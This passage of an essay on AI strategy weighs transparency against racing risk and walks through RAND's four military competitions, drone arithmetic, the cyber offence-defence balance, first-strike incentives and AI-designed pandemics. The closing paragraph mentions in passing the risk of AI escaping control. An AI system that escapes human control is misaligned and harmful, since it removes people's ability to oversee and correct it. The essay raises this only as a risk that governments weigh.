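Kreps's proposal also conflicts with *Racing to the Precipice*, in which knowing rivals' capabilities makes a disaster more likely. Both claims could be true, because Kreps is mainly concerned with war between states, while Armstrong and his colleagues are mainly concerned with accidents. A government that published its laboratories' progress might reassure foreign generals but put more pressure on foreign developers. It could reduce that pressure by also publishing evidence of its safety work.

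### Does AI favour attack or defence?

How much a country loses by falling behind depends partly on whether it can defend itself against a rival with better AI. In the RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, Heitzenrater, Frelinger and colleagues (2026) break this problem into four contests: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, centralised against decentralised command, and cyber offence against cyber defence. They advise the US armed forces to use AI for mass, deception, cyber resilience and "mission command", in which commanders set a goal and let subordinates decide how to reach it.

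ScienceBlog's *The next war will be won* describes the example behind the advice on mass, in which 950 cheap drones defeat a smaller number of better ones. The calculation uses a model from the First World War. If every unit can fire at every enemy unit, a force's strength is its quality multiplied by the square of its numbers. If there are 300 better drones, each nine times as effective, their strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, compared with 950², or 902,500, for the cheap ones. The cheap drones would win with about 300 left.

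Having more drones helps both attackers and defenders, so the importance of numbers favours the country with more factories more than it favours either attack or defence. It also weakens the case that a lead of several months in AI models would bring military dominance, because a rival could make up for worse software with more drones.

The contest between hiding and finding matters most for nuclear deterrence. The RAND team's advice to invest in deception fits James Fearon's doubts about a disarming first strike better than it fits Aschenbrenner's expectations, because deception would have little point if AI made everything visible. But the team assessed warfare in general and did not test a first strike against a nuclear power.

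*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) examines dozens of features of cyber conflict and finds that AI will help attackers in some respects and defenders in others. For example, attackers benefit from surprise and can easily act through proxies, but skills developed for attack also inform defence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, Sulmeyer (2026) argues that cyber operations have been mostly tactical and that AI could make them strategically useful, partly by easing the shortage of experts. The Firefox developers' experience with Claude Mythos Preview shows that AI can give defenders expertise too, but many operators of power grids and hospitals take far longer to install software fixes.

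Better defence can also increase the temptation to strike first. An intruder who has found a secret flaw can save it for a crisis. If defenders have a 10 per cent chance of fixing the flaw each month, it has a 73 per cent chance of lasting three months. If AI raises their monthly chance to 50 per cent, that figure falls to about 13 per cent. The defenders are much safer over the long run, but the intruder has a reason to use the flaw at once.

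Fearon expects the main threat from AGI to come from individuals and small groups rather than from either great power. He worries that AGI will help them make biological, chemical or radiological weapons and turn societies against themselves. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises in which 119 people faced a related crisis, a pandemic caused by the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The capabilities it discusses include early warning and the ability to monitor the spread of dangerous AI.

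A lead over the other would give neither the United States nor China much protection from such a virus. If racing makes dangerous tools spread faster, the pandemics they cause are part of the shared loss L. A government that counts only the risk of AI escaping control will then underestimate pL, and therefore the case for holding back.
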